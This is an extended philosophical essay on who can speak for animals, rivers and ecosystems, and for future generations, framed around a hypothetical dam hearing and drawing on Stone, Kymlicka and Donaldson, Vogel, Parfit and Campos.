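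Captivity can also change what an animal wants. Vinke and colleagues describe work by two zoologists who found that hand-raised farm mink became good swimmers only if they got used to water early in life. So if an adult mink from a bare cage ignores a pool, the cage may be the reason. Captivity doesn't remove every want, since Mason's mink worked hard to swim even after their ancestors had been farmed for more than seventy generations. But when a captive animal ignores something, that is poor evidence that it has no interest in it.

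Experience can also distort the results in the other direction. Nielsen and colleagues describe mink that grew up with a bowl of water and then lost it for four months. These mink developed more stereotypies and chewed their tails more than mink that had never had a bowl. So a test that gives an animal a pleasure and then takes it away may partly measure the distress of losing it. Researchers can address this by raising animals in different conditions and comparing their choices as adults, but that takes much longer than a week-long test with weighted doors.

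Sometimes an animal wants what will hurt it. An eel that follows the fastest current into a turbine is doing what worked for its ancestors before turbines existed. The philosophers Pepper and Healey argue in *Interspecies Justice* that an animal's will should still settle a matter when the animal has a strong enough interest in deciding it and is competent to do so. Competence, they argue, varies from one decision to another. They give the example of Esther, a pet pig who can decide when to root in the garden and whether she wants someone to groom her. They think people should treat a refusal in such matters as final, rather than weigh it against their own view of what is good for her.

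On this view, the eel is competent to choose between warmer and cooler water, but not between two channels when one hides a turbine. That seems right, but the advocate still has to decide where the animal's competence ends, and she may be tempted to judge it competent whenever it agrees with her. A reasonable safeguard is to ask whether the animal could detect the danger. If it could and goes ahead anyway, its choice deserves much more weight.

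All of these methods assume that the animal has feelings. In *Using economic techniques to assess what animals value*, Mason and colleagues say explicitly that feelings motivate behaviour in humans and that, if other animals are similar, their preferences will reveal what gives them pleasure. The methods can't establish whether other animals are similar. A robot vacuum cleaner will go round a lot of furniture to reach its charger, but nobody thinks it enjoys charging. Effort is good evidence of how much an animal cares only when there is other evidence that it can care at all, such as a suitable nervous system or guarding an injury.

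There is little doubt that mink are sentient. The political theorist Ladwig (2015), in *Animal Rights*, counts all vertebrates, including fish, and at least some cephalopods, such as octopuses, as sentient, but allows that the exact boundary is open to dispute. Eels therefore qualify, which is a firmer answer than Feinberg gave. Mussels on the same riverbed probably don't, though they close their shells when disturbed. An advocate for the mussels can describe what they need to stay alive, but she would have to admit that they may not feel anything if they go without it.

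### Can animals speak for themselves?

In a laboratory test, a human asks the question and decides what to do with the answer. The Canadian political philosophers Will Kymlicka and Sue Donaldson want animals to have more influence than that. In *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship* (2014), they argue that people brought domesticated animals into human society as a caste of servants, so justice requires making these animals full members, as it does for the descendants of slaves. They propose citizenship for domesticated animals, rights to territory for wild ones, and a right of residence for animals such as urban foxes that live among people without cooperating with them.

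Kymlicka and Donaldson's main example is a pair of oxen, Bill and Lou, who ploughed the fields of Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. When Lou injured his leg, Bill refused to work in a yoke with another ox. The college decided to kill them both and serve them as hamburgers in its cafeteria, and turned down a sanctuary's offer to keep them for free. Kymlicka and Donaldson think the oxen should have had the same rights as other retired workers. They also think citizens like Bill and Lou can help shape the rules they live under, provided that people pay attention to what the animals do as well as to what anyone says about them. They take this model from disability rights, where people with severe cognitive disabilities take part through others who know them well.

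Donaldson (2020), in *Animal Agora*, suggests two ways for domesticated animals to take part. People could listen better to animals in the places where they already live and work, or could give them public commons where humans and animals meet without a plan. Such commons would partly address the problem of restricted options, since an animal that can wander may show a preference that no researcher thought to test.

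Donaldson and Kymlicka's book *Animals and the Right to Politics* (2025) extends the argument to animals' own societies. In Meijer's interview *Doing Politics with Animals*, Donaldson discusses a troop of olive baboons whose high-ranking, aggressive males died of tuberculosis. The survivors lived together more peacefully and continued to do so. Donaldson says they experienced an alternative, preferred it and acted as a group to maintain it, without having thought about politics in the abstract. In an essay for GLOBALCIT, a citizenship observatory, Donaldson and Kymlicka add that young rhesus macaques from strict hierarchies become more peaceful when they grow up with the more tolerant stump-tailed macaques.

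Whether or not we call it politics, the baboons' behaviour changed when their circumstances did, which suggests that an advocate should vary an animal's circumstances before deciding what it wants. An observer who had watched the troop only before the epidemic might have concluded that baboons like living with bullies.

Ladwig, writing about the pair's earlier book *Zoopolis*, objects that none of this amounts to political participation. He agrees that domesticated animals should belong to a particular state, with people responsible for protecting them. But he argues that an animal has no interest in taking part in politics as such, because it can't form the idea of a political community or of itself as a citizen. A dog in a park may start conversations between neighbours and even lead the council to change its rules. But the dog doesn't aim at these effects, and in Ladwig's view only someone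 who knowingly joins the debate is a political agent.

Donaldson replies that such critics demand too much. She prefers an account of agency from the political theorist Sharon Krause, in which an individual exercises agency by affirming its own existence through concrete action in the world and needn't intend to change an institution. She also warns that if only those who can argue in the abstract may rule, everyone else becomes a ward of self-appointed guardians.

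Ladwig seems right about what animals understand. A dog wouldn't understand being denied a vote as an insult. But he accepts that animals have interests in moving and acting freely and in living in a stimulating environment, and those interests support much of the practical programme despite his objection. If Bill won't work with a new ox, a farmer who cares about Bill's interests has reason to stop making him do so, whether or not Bill is a citizen.

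Participation reduces the advocate's power without removing it. Bill clearly refused, but somebody had to decide whether he did so because he was grieving, disliked the other ox or had finished with ploughing. Participation also helps some animals much more than others. Kymlicka and Donaldson acknowledge that people couldn't share a political community with spitting cobras or blue whales, and the same is surely true of eels. The theory could at most protect the river as the eels' territory, and a human would have to claim that protection for them.

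### Decoding animal calls with AI

Machine learning can find patterns in animal calls that people miss, which has raised hopes that animals might one day tell their advocates what they want. In April 2025, Google announced DolphinGemma, a model developed with the Georgia Institute of Technology and the Wild Dolphin Project, which has recorded Atlantic spotted dolphins for decades. The model predicts which sound is likely to come next, much as a language model predicts the next word. This may help researchers find structure in the recordings, but the model can predict a whistle without identifying what any whistle means.

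In *Machine learning algorithms can predict emotional valence across ungulate vocalizations* (2025), Romain Lefèvre, Ciara Sypherd and Élodie Briefer trained a model to separate calls that went with good feelings from calls that went with bad ones. It was right about 89 per cent of the time across seven kinds of hoofed animal, including cows and pigs. A farmer could use a similar model to notice trouble in a barn at night.

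But people first had to label the calls, largely by judging whether each animal was in a pleasant or an unpleasant situation when it made them. The accuracy figure measures how well the model reproduces those judgements. If the researchers had wrongly assumed that pigs enjoy some situation, the model would have learned the mistake and its score would have been just as high. Researchers would still need choice tests, demand tests or physiological evidence to find the error.

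Even with a correct translation, an advocate would know only what an animal was signalling, which may differ from what is in its interest. A dog may whine for chocolate, for example, even though chocolate is poisonous to dogs. If researchers identified the call a mink makes when it can't get to its pool, they could learn more quickly what the weighted doors already showed. But a mink that had never seen a pool might never make that call, even if it would be better off with one.

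## Does an ecosystem have interests of its own?

The conservation trust at the dam hearing says that the river itself needs its spring flood, apart from what the eels need. Researchers can test how much a mink wants to swim by adding weights to the door it must push open to reach water, but they can't run a test like that on a river.

The American law professor Christopher Stone (1972), in *Should Trees Have Standing?*, thought it makes good sense to say that an ecosystem has interests of its own. He wanted courts to appoint guardians for rivers, forests and other natural objects, much as they do for people who can't manage their own affairs. A guardian could inspect a river, sue polluters in its name and speak for it when officials set water quality standards. Government departments already did some of this work, but they also had to please many interest groups, so Stone wanted the river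 to have independent counsel.

Christopher Stone expected critics to object that nobody could judge what a river needs, and he replied that natural objects make their needs fairly plain. He could tell that his lawn needed water because it was yellowing, had bald spots and lacked spring underfoot. He was surer of this than the Attorney General could be that "the United States" wanted to appeal against a court's decision. A lawyer for a stand of pines in heavy smog could likewise be more confident that the pines wanted the smog stopped than company directors could be that "the corporation" wanted to pay a dividend.

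### What does a lawn need?

Stone was right that it is often easier to tell what keeps grass green than what is good for a country, but a dog, a lawn and a river don't all need water in the same sense.

Without water, a dog suffers and dies, and a grass plant dies too, though it presumably feels nothing. A lawn is more than its grass plants, because somebody has to keep them short and green. If the owner stops watering and mowing, taller plants will take over, and in a wet climate the lawn may become a wood. The owner has lost her lawn and some grass plants have died, but it is hard to name anything else that is worse off. When Stone said that his lawn needed water, he was talking partly about the plants and partly about what he wanted from his garden.

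A river that loses its spring flood is more like a neglected lawn than a thirsty dog. It will drop its silt in different places, and new fish and plants will replace some of those that live there now. The river needs the flood to remain the kind of river it is, just as the car in Feinberg's example needs petrol to run, but it may be no worse off as a different kind of river.

Stone noticed part of this difficulty. In a footnote, he wrote that it is easier to say the pines want the smog stopped than to say the mountain, the planet or the cosmos cares about the pines. He thought that the bigger the thing is, the less certain anyone can be about what it wants. He also imagined a guardian suing polluters on behalf of a stream and losing, then another suing them on behalf of the whole river system, and he wondered whether a third might sue for the entire water cycle. Stone thought judges could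 manage such overlaps with ordinary procedures. They probably could, but they couldn't use those procedures to determine whether the pollution had harmed the stream, the river system or the water cycle.

### Interests without feelings

Some philosophers think that a tree can have interests although it feels nothing. In 1978, Kenneth Goodpaster argued that pleasure and pain evolved because they help animals avoid threats to life. According to Katie McShane's *Individualist Biocentrism vs. Holism Revisited* (2014), he concluded that an animal's interests lie in what its feelings help it to achieve, such as getting food and avoiding injury. An amoeba feels no pleasure, but it too moves towards what keeps it alive and away from what would harm it, so on this view it has interests.

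The American philosopher Paul Taylor built an ethical theory on a similar idea in *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (1981). The College of Charleston's teaching notes, *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature"*, summarise his view that every organism is a goal-directed centre of life with a good of its own. Crushing a tree's roots is bad for the tree even though the tree has no experiences, and people can see this by judging events from the tree's "point of view". Taylor said this only of organisms, so in his view the willows on the riverbank have a good of their own but the river valley doesn't.

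The comparison with applause is less convincing for creatures that have feelings. Evolution selects largely for survival and reproduction, but a contented woman who never wanted children hasn't damaged her interests by not having any. Her feelings and aims seem to be part of what is good for her. A tree has neither, so a critic can ask whether anything matters to it. *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities* (Dussault, 2018) discusses a challenge of this sort from the philosopher Wayne Sumner's criticism of objective theories of welfare. Still, if interests don't require desires, a tree probably has some interests, though they may count for very little beside a dog's.

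### Goals and by-products

A lake can also seem to regulate itself, so followers of Taylor need a reason to attribute interests only to organisms. According to McShane, they found one in evolution, using an account of function that began with the philosopher Larry Wright. On this account, the heart's function is to pump blood because animals have hearts today as a result of past hearts pumping blood. Pumping blood is therefore one of the body's goals, and one of its interests. Ecosystems don't reproduce, so natural selection can't give them goals in the same way.

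In 1988, the philosopher Harley Cahen objected to the idea that ecosystems have interests. He distinguished a system's genuine goals from by-products, which are incidental effects of what its parts do, and argued that only goals can give rise to interests. An ecosystem could have goals if natural selection favoured some whole communities over others, but mainstream biologists explained ecosystems by selection among individuals. Cahen concluded that an ecosystem's apparent goals, such as stability, are by-products and can't be the basis of a duty to the ecosystem.

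*Doubts about integrity and stability of ecosystems* gives the example of islands that hurricanes often hit. An important tree species there may evolve a thicker trunk and grow close to the ground, which can make the whole ecosystem more resistant to storms. But selection favours the squat trees because they survive and leave seeds, and the shelter they give to everything else is a side effect. The philosopher Holmes Rolston sets out a similar objection, that there is only struggle beyond an organism's skin. Young pines smother each other, for instance, and black walnuts poison their neighbours.

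McShane thinks this use of natural selection fails. Biologists used to argue about what the "unit of selection" was, but they now recognise that the phrase covered several roles. Genes make copies of themselves, while either genes or species accumulate adaptations over time. Organisms interact directly with the environment, but so do groups and perhaps ecosystems. None of these roles belongs to organisms alone, so none justifies Taylor's limit.

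McShane also objects that natural selection explains only what was useful in the past. By that standard, even the eel that swims into the turbine is serving its interests, and an organism built in a laboratory would have no interests, even if it were identical to a natural one. She adds that organisms themselves increasingly look like ecosystems. The human body contains about 10,000 species of bacteria, which help to regulate its metabolism, immune system and moods.

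These objections show that evolutionary history is the wrong test for interests but, as McShane acknowledges, they don't show that ecosystems would pass a better one. Anyone who says that an ecosystem has interests must still explain why those interests belong to the ecosystem and not to the person describing it.

Suppose fertiliser washes into a clear lake and algae turn it green. Some plants and fish die, while the algae and other fish thrive. Once we have listed everything that gained or lost, saying that the lake lost too seems to add nothing. A lichen, by contrast, is a fungus and an alga that live together so closely that most people take them for a single plant, and it seems reasonable to say that drought is bad for the lichen. A river valley is much more loosely connected, so it probably has no interests of its own, though some very close-knit ecosystems might.

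### What does ecosystem health measure?

People call ecosystems healthy or sick. The philosopher Peter Wenz (1983) thought a healthy ecosystem was much like a healthy plant or animal, because its diversity lets it respond to change without losing its integrity. The ecologist Jonathan Newman, in *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments*, agrees that an ecosystem can function well or badly. In his view, "healthy" and "degraded" describe how an ecosystem operates, including how stable it is and how well it recovers from disturbance, but don't imply that anything is going well or badly for the ecosystem itself.

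Ecologists can measure the oxygen in a lake, count its species and see how quickly it recovers after a drought, but these measurements don't show which condition is healthy. A green lake full of algae can be very stable, and may return to green after people try to clean it. People who call it unhealthy are comparing it with a clear lake, which they prefer for reasons such as swimming and fishing.

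Anyone who restores an ecosystem has to choose a baseline, the past condition to aim for. In the 1960s, the US Army Corps of Engineers turned Florida's winding Kissimmee River into a straight canal to control floods. Engineers later filled in part of the canal and sent water back through the old bends, using the river as it was before the canal as their model. But a land developer had already dredged parts of that river in the 1880s. Measuring how closely today's river resembles the river of the 1950s can't show that the 1950s are a better target than the 1870s.

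People who live in a place may also disagree with officials about what is natural there. The Lancaster University notes describe a man named Miguel, who lived beside a protected park in Spain's Sierra Nevada. He pointed to a wall he had built from local stone and said the wall was nature and the park was artificial.

Climate change makes an ecosystem's past a less useful guide to restoring it. McShane describes projects in Colorado that try to turn farmland back into shortgrass prairie. Restorers could once assume that whatever had done well in a place would do well there again, but the old prairie may not survive in the new climate. In *Refocusing Ecocentrism* (1999), Hettinger and Throop use the loss and return of Yellowstone's wolves to show the trouble with an ethic that relies on stability. Many ecologists now study systems that aren't very stable, and Hettinger and Throop defend the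 wildness of natural systems instead of their stability.

Stone ran into the problem of baselines when he asked how much a polluter should pay. He suggested the cost of making the environment whole, such as dredging a river and restocking it with fish, and he assumed the $1 billion estimate for saving Lake Erie was based on such costs. But he saw that, taken literally, this rule would freeze the environment in its present state, however much people lost as a result.

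Stone gave the example of a nuclear plant that would save a million homes a dollar a year each but warm the sea enough to threaten a rare kind of sea urchin. As a compromise, a court could make the company start an urchin colony elsewhere. That might save the species, but it would do nothing for the dead urchins, and it is unclear whether it would compensate the ocean. He acknowledged that judges who put a price on such losses are really deciding what society will value.

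### Does it matter that nature is silent?

Some environmental writers think people would know what nature wants if they listened more carefully. One of them, Scott Friskics, wrote that a mountain near his home speaks to him and calls him out of his cabin. The philosopher Steven Vogel (2006), in *The Silence of Nature*, replies that speaking involves taking part in a conversation, where anyone who makes a claim must be ready to give reasons for it and answer objections. The mountain gives Friskics no reasons and asks him for none, so Vogel concludes that it makes no claims and doesn't speak.

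Vogel distinguishes translators from ventriloquists. If a translator misreports a Portuguese witness, the witness could in principle learn English and correct her. A ventriloquist's dummy has nothing to say, so it could never correct the ventriloquist. Vogel thinks that people who claim to speak for a wolf or a mountain are ventriloquists, and that they are politically dangerous if they pretend to be translators, because they can make claims without taking responsibility for them. He adds that natural things may still have rights, and that people may have duties towards them, but people have to argue for those rights and duties in their own names.

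Vogel's warning is useful against people who claim to report what a river has said, but he goes too far when he says that nobody can represent something that could never speak for itself. A trustee represents interests, which a creature can have without holding any opinions. The biologist would be a ventriloquist only if she presented her own view of what eels need as the eels' opinion.

In *Nature (and Politics)*, the political theorist Andrew Dobson (2008) says that Vogel overlooks the French sociologist Bruno Latour's point that humans need spokespeople in politics too. Politicians speak imperfectly for voters, as scientists do for nature. Latour wrote of "speech prostheses" that help non-humans take part, and a gauge that records a river's flow might be one. Dobson adds that political theorists have written much about speaking but very little about listening. He wonders how different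 climate politics might have been if people had paid attention when glaciers first showed signs of melting.

Latour is right that people who speak for other humans make mistakes too, but voters can correct their representatives. A gauge can show that a river's advocate is wrong about how much water is in the river, but not that she is wrong about how much would be good for it.

The Australian political theorist Robyn Eckersley makes representation depend on being affected, which doesn't require speech. In *The Green State* (2004), she applied a version of the all-affected principle to decisions that create risks and included non-human beings among those affected. A Carnegie Council commentary discusses her category of "crimes against nature", which covers intentional and systematic acts that wipe out a species, and treats these acts as direct offences against the non-human world. Eckersley's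 approach avoids Vogel's objection and works well for animals. But it doesn't settle whether a river can be a victim, because a dam can change a river without making anything worse for the river itself.

### The river as a relative

In many Indigenous traditions, a river is a relative or an ancestor. Newman briefly describes philosophies in which nature and living beings are kin and have a sacred or ancestral value that doesn't depend on people conferring it. New Zealand's law on the Whanganui River, which the Māori of the region regard as an ancestor, calls it "an indivisible and living whole" (quoted in Traub's 2021 obituary of Stone).

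This changes what an advocate represents. If the river is an ancestor, she represents a relationship that includes the water, living people and their descendants, and she speaks as a member of the family. Someone can tend her grandfather's grave because she knows what the family owes him, without first proving that he still has a welfare. The comparison is imperfect, because in many of these traditions the river is alive, but it suggests that an advocate may not need to establish whether ecosystems have goals. The family can also choose its speaker and correct her if she gets its obligations wrong, which provides some of the authorisation and accountability that O'Neill thought nature's advocates must do without.

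Vogel is suspicious of such traditions. He discusses an Apache practice in which an elder responds to someone's misdeed by telling a moral tale set at a particular place, so that the wrongdoer remembers the tale whenever he passes there. Vogel takes the example from the writer David Abram, who treats the place as an active participant. Vogel objects that the elder is the one speaking, and that attributing the lesson to the place saves the elder from having to justify it. The elder could avoid justifying the lesson this way, but everyone present can presumably see who is talking. Whether they can challenge the elder depends on how the community works, which can't be determined from Vogel's second-hand account.

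Newman suggests that philosophers in his own tradition might ask why duties of kinship should bind anyone outside the family. An outsider may not believe the river is anyone's ancestor, but he can see that his neighbours have duties to it that matter greatly to them. That is a strong reason for him to give them a large say in what happens to it.

The idea of kinship also helps with a conflict Newman imagines in a tropical rainforest. Managers ban hunting and clearing to protect the ecosystem for its own sake, although an Indigenous community has depended on the forest for generations. If the forest and the community belong to one family, separating them damages part of what the managers set out to protect.

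### What can an advocate still defend?

Even if the river has no interests of its own, the trust's ecologist can still make most of her case by citing the interests of the eels, the otters and the people who will live in the valley in 2100. *What is sentience?* distinguishes duties regarding a tree from duties to it. Trees store carbon and produce oxygen, which helps keep the world habitable for beings that do have interests. People may therefore have a duty not to cut down a tree even though they owe the tree itself nothing.

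Stone accepted that people could see his proposal as a way to represent human interests. Pollution in a lake may hurt the man who sells bait, the man who rents out rowboats and the owners of summer homes, but each may lose too little to sue. A guardian could combine their losses into one claim in the lake's name and could also represent unborn generations. The lake wouldn't need interests of its own for a guardian to be useful in these ways. In remarks reproduced in WWALS's *Eulogy for Christopher Stone* (2021), Stone pointed out that corporations and nations can't speak either, so they hire lawyers.

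The ecologist can also argue that people value the river for its own sake. Newman compares this to valuing a work of art and, like Feinberg on the Taj Mahal, holds that any duty is to the people who value it. He thinks such attitudes give people real but limited reasons to protect an ecosystem, because the reasons depend on somebody caring about it. McShane leaves open a stronger view, that damage to an ecosystem can be bad even if it harms neither the ecosystem nor anyone else. Anyone who holds that view must explain what counts as damage, why it is bad, and how to weigh it against the welfare of people and animals.

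These arguments do little to protect a place that no sentient creature depends on and nobody cares about, such as a pool of microbes deep in a cave. If a company wanted to fill the pool with concrete, an advocate could argue only that somebody might want to study it one day. People who find that unacceptable have good reason to keep looking for a better account of what is good for an ecosystem.

At the dam hearing, this question matters less, because so many animals and people depend on the river. But it should change what the ecologist says. If she says the river needs its spring flood, the company's lawyer can reasonably ask how she knows. She would do better to say that without the flood, young fish will lose the wet meadows where they feed. The lawyer would then have to dispute the evidence about the fish.

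## What can be said on behalf of people not yet born?

The planning official who speaks for the people of 2100 at the dam hearing has one advantage over the river's advocate, because nobody doubts that people will have interests. They will need clean water and somewhere safe to live. But they don't exist yet, and the panel's decision will affect which people are born and help shape their tastes.

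### Can someone who doesn't exist have a representative?

The political philosopher Andre Santos Campos thinks people not yet born cannot be represented. Campos (2020), in *Representing the Future*, argues that representation is a relationship in which the representative takes on duties and the represented gain a political standing they didn't have before. Voters in an election can give or refuse their consent, but an official who speaks for future people has to invent the people he represents, and so owes his duties to his own invention. Campos thinks such an advocate could bring almost anything into politics in the name of future people.

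Campos also denies that we can represent future people by choosing someone who resembles them or happens to want what they will want. A school council made up of teachers, parents and pupils may be representative of all of them without representing the school in its dealings with outsiders. He accepts that trustees, guardians and advocates can protect future people, but argues that they stand above the people they protect, whereas a political representative speaks for equals.

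This dispute is partly about the word "representative", and the official could give up that title and go on arguing about flood safety. A more serious objection is that people who don't exist have no rights or interests for him to defend. Könczöl (2013) accepts this in *Future Generations and Deliberative Democracy* and proposes representing living people's interest in posterity. For example, a farmer may want the valley to remain a good place to live after her death. This gives the official real constituents, but it protects future people only as far as the living care about them, and the farmer may care mainly about her own grandchildren.

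In *Enfranchising the future*, Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey describe a common reply that future people will have rights once they exist, and that those rights can limit what anyone may do now. Suppose a contractor uses weak concrete in the dam, which collapses in 2100 and kills a girl born in 2090. Although she had no rights when he poured the concrete, she had them when the dam collapsed, and that seems enough to condemn him. Campos may be right about what the official should call himself, but the panel still has good reason to listen to the official.

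### Children as "semi-future" people

Campos wants politicians to help future people indirectly, by representing today's children properly. He argues that elected politicians should treat children as part of the public they represent, because children are citizens and live under the law. He doesn't propose giving children the vote, because lowering the voting age would still leave out infants, and parents given extra votes would probably use them to support what they already wanted. He also cites evidence that young adults take more risks than older ones.

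A girl born today already has an interest in living to old age and in taking part in politics as an adult. Campos calls children "semi-future" because their present interests extend so far ahead. A boy born just before she turns eighteen will have the same interests at birth that she has now, so a policy that protects her for life will probably protect him too, although nobody had him in mind. Generations replace each other gradually, so politicians who kept representing each new set of children would keep extending this protection to people born later.

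The proposal requires no new institutions and very little guesswork about strangers. But Campos admits that it falls short of representing future people, and it helps them only where their interests coincide with those of children already alive. These interests sometimes differ. For example, Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey point out that young people may prefer measures to adapt to climate change, which help fairly soon, to emission cuts, whose benefits come much later.

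The conflict would be sharper if engineers expected the dam to be safe for 150 years and then to become dangerous and ruinously expensive to remove. No child alive today is likely to live to see that, so politicians could represent all of today's children perfectly and still approve the dam.

Beyleveld, Düwell and Spahn, in *Why and How Should We Represent Future Generations in Policy Making?*, offer an argument that might close this gap. Today's children will have duties to their own children, who will have duties to theirs. Anyone who builds a dangerous dam makes those duties harder to fulfil, and so wrongs the children alive now. Campos rejects similar arguments because he thinks later people's interests can count today only as interests that living children have. The argument is quite persuasive for a generation or two, since parents want to be able to keep their children safe. Over 10,000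 years, however, it would have to pass through about 400 generations, and it seems strange to say that drowning people that far in the future is wrong because it frustrates their parents' duties.

In a later book, *The Semi-Future Democracy*, Campos (2024) uses the term "non-overlapping future" for a time when everyone alive will have been born after everyone alive today has died. He suggests testing ideas about that future by applying them to the past, asking for example whether medieval landlords governed us, or whether past dictators represented us when they spoke of their nation's future. His students disagree about such questions, which he takes as a sign that political concepts may not apply across long periods. The test makes representation look doubtful, but it seems to cast less doubt on harm. If a Roman mine still poisoned a village's stream, most of the villagers would probably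 say that the Romans had harmed them.

### Would the dam harm anyone born after it?

The British philosopher Derek Parfit found a difficulty even with that. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Könczöl quotes, he observed that a person conceived a month earlier or later would have been somebody else. Major policies change whom people meet and when they have children. After a century or two, Parfit thought, a community might contain nobody who would have been born if it had chosen a different policy. He called the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem.

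Suppose the panel approves the dam and a welder comes to the valley to work on it. He marries a local teacher, and their great-granddaughter Nora is born in 2090. By then the reservoir is full of silt, and its water makes Nora ill for several weeks a year, though she is glad to be alive. If the panel had refused the dam, the welder would have worked elsewhere and never met the teacher. Other people would have lived in the valley, including a healthy boy called Sam.

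Harming someone usually means making her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Nora wouldn't have existed without the dam, and her life is worth living, so the dam hasn't made her worse off. By this standard the panel hasn't harmed her, though it seems obvious that it has. It hasn't harmed Sam either, since he was never born. The same reasoning applies to everyone in the valley whose birth depended on the dam. The panel apparently hasn't harmed any of them, even though it has filled the valley with sick people instead of healthy ones.

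Parfit thought such choices showed that we need a new theory of beneficence, not that they are acceptable. He hadn't found that theory, and in the meantime, he wrote, "we should conceal this problem from those who will decide" whether to use more nuclear energy.

The problem is especially awkward for advocates. Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, imagines representatives of future people voting on whether to deplete or conserve resources. Each policy would bring different people into existence, so however the representatives voted, they could say they had served the people who came to exist. At the hearing, Nora's advocate would have to support the dam and Sam's would have to oppose it.

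Children who are already alive don't raise this difficulty, because a dam can make them worse off than they would have been without it. This is an advantage of Campos's proposal, but it doesn't apply to anyone whose birth depends on the decision.

### A minimum for whoever is born

The threshold reply redefines harm so that an act harms a person if it leaves her below a decent minimum, even if no better life was possible for her. Beyleveld and colleagues mention Meyer and Rivera-López as philosophers who have developed the idea. If the minimum includes safe water, the panel has harmed Nora, and she can complain about the water without having to wish she had never been born.

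The reply doesn't cover losses above the minimum. Suppose Nora's water is safe but the valley is much poorer and duller than Sam's would have been. She is above the minimum, so the panel hasn't harmed her, yet the panel still seems to have chosen badly. To explain why, we would need another principle, such as that it is worse to bring about people with poor lives when different people could have had good ones. That principle may well be right, but it doesn't imply that the panel has wronged anybody.

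It is also hard to decide where the minimum should be. If it is very low, the living are allowed to leave their successors in misery. If it is high, most parents in history have harmed their children by having them. A couple in a village without clean water would harm their daughter by conceiving her, though she might be very glad to be alive. A defender of the threshold could reply that the couple have a good excuse, because no child of theirs could have had clean water, whereas the panel could have chosen a future in which the valley's residents did. That distinction seems reasonable, but it means we can't tell from the threshold alone who has acted wrongly.

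Beyleveld and colleagues argue instead that people have basic rights simply as agents, meaning beings who act for purposes of their own, so it doesn't matter which agents come to exist. The panel should compare an act that leaves safe water for whoever lives in the valley with one that doesn't. Fire regulations work in much the same way. A hotel must provide an exit for whoever sleeps in room 12, and it can't defend a locked door by showing that this guest came only because the room was cheap.

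A critic could say that Nora would waive her right to clean water, since she owes her existence to the violation. But nobody can ask her beforehand. Beyleveld and colleagues compare future people to an unconscious patient, who a doctor should presume wants treatment. This may not settle what it means to harm someone like Nora, but without knowing who she is, the official can still defend the claim to the panel that whoever drinks from the reservoir in 2100 will fall ill.

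### What will they like?

The official has less support for saying that the people of 2100 will miss the river. Beyleveld and colleagues ask whether people should preserve wilderness for descendants who may grow up in cities and no longer value it. Future people's preferences will depend on their circumstances, and present decisions create many of those circumstances. Zwarthoed notes that the preferences of the next few generations are therefore partly predictable, because the living pass on their values through education and institutions.

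However, a prediction of this kind can come true because someone acted on it. Suppose the company predicts that the people of 2100 will love the reservoir, and the conservation trust predicts that they will love the wild river. If the panel approves the dam, local children will learn to sail on the reservoir, and the company will probably be right. If the panel refuses it, they will learn to fish in the river, and the trust will probably be right. Each side can honestly predict that future people will approve of its plan, so their approval isn't a good reason to prefer either one.

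Claims about health are much less vulnerable to this objection. People who grow up beside a contaminated reservoir may become fond of it, but its water will still be unsafe to drink. Zwarthoed lists fresh air, clean water and nutritious food among the things that people will need even in circumstances very different from ours. Theorists of basic need try to work out what else belongs on such a list.

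Even these claims become less certain as they become more specific. The people of 2100 will need food, but whether they need the valley's wheat fields depends on what they eat and how they grow it. Better medicine might also make some present dangers trivial. The official should therefore state the need first and then give his evidence that the dam threatens it.

Future people will also disagree with each other. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey point out that each generation will probably have its own view of when people should bear the costs of climate policy, and that people within a generation will have conflicting interests too. An advocate who says what "future generations" want is usually siding with some future people against others.

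### Allen Tough's letter from the future

In 1993 Allen Tough, a futurist at the University of Toronto, published a letter to the living, written as if from future people. To prepare it, he imagined five people living on four continents several decades later and asked students around the world to play the part of future generations. According to Jae, a scholar who has criticised the letter, its seven recommendations ranged from creating a sustainable environment to eliminating nuclear and biological weapons.

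A longer version, Allen Tough's *A Message From Future Generations*, shows his own views more clearly. Tough says he read its opening to 800 people at a conference in Kyoto in 1994. Its accompanying reading list, *The Ten Most Useful Books for Understanding Our Perspective*, includes a book by Tough himself. Some of the message's requests are hard to dispute, such as avoiding nuclear war. But Tough's future people also ask the living to triple their research on the future, complain that the search for other civilisations in the galaxy receives only a fifth of the resources it should, and suggest a worldwide limit of one child per woman.

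Tough studied the future for a living and had a long-standing interest in extraterrestrial intelligence. In 1988, he had asked sixty people immersed in studying the future to rate 26 possible goals for human civilisation. His future people sound very much like his colleagues. He wasn't trying to deceive anyone, since he let readers decide whether the message had come from the sky or from his imagination, and added that it didn't really matter which.

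But it does matter, because a request for more search funding is harder to question when it seems to come from readers' grandchildren. If Tough had made the request in his own name, readers could have asked him why the search deserved the money. Asking students to join in doesn't remove the problem either, because they were also alive in the 1990s.

Jae objects that Tough assumed future people would want what present people want. The one-child rule is a good example, because fear of overpopulation was common when Tough wrote, whereas many governments now worry about too few births. The rule also seems at odds with the message's plea to "give us a chance to be born", which was about nuclear weapons. Tough thought the speakers represented people born over roughly the next forty years. The oldest of those people are now about thirty and can be asked what they think of the rule.

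Jae's criticism applies less well to the request to avoid nuclear war, which doesn't depend on a guess about anyone's tastes. But he gives another example of how wrong an advocate can be. In 1947 the Canadian politician John Gibson, speaking about the repeal of a law that restricted Chinese immigration, told the House of Commons that it had a solemn responsibility to later generations to "keep this Canada white". Many Canadians in those generations are descended from people he wanted to keep out. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey warn that speaking for future people can be a convenient way for representatives to advance their own agenda. Gibson's speech suggests that an advocate may also do this sincerely.

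### Should an advocate predict or keep options open?

Advocates who don't trust their own predictions can try to leave future people free to decide for themselves. According to *Why Consider Future Generations And How to Consider Them More Fully* (Holland, 2014), serious futurists now rarely try to predict the future and instead describe a range of scenarios, so that today's decision makers can see more options and dangers. Keeping options open goes further, because it leaves the choices to the people who will live with the results.

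Feinberg defended a similar idea for children. As Campos explains, he thought a child has some rights because of the adult she will become. Parents don't know whether their daughter will want to be a chemist or a farmer, but they can make sure she learns to read. Thompson's trustees would protect future voters' ability to govern themselves for much the same reason. In the message, Tough similarly asks for roughly equal opportunities for every generation and says nobody needs a detailed blueprint of the future. That is probably the message's most defensible request, because it depends so little on Tough's other enthusiasms.

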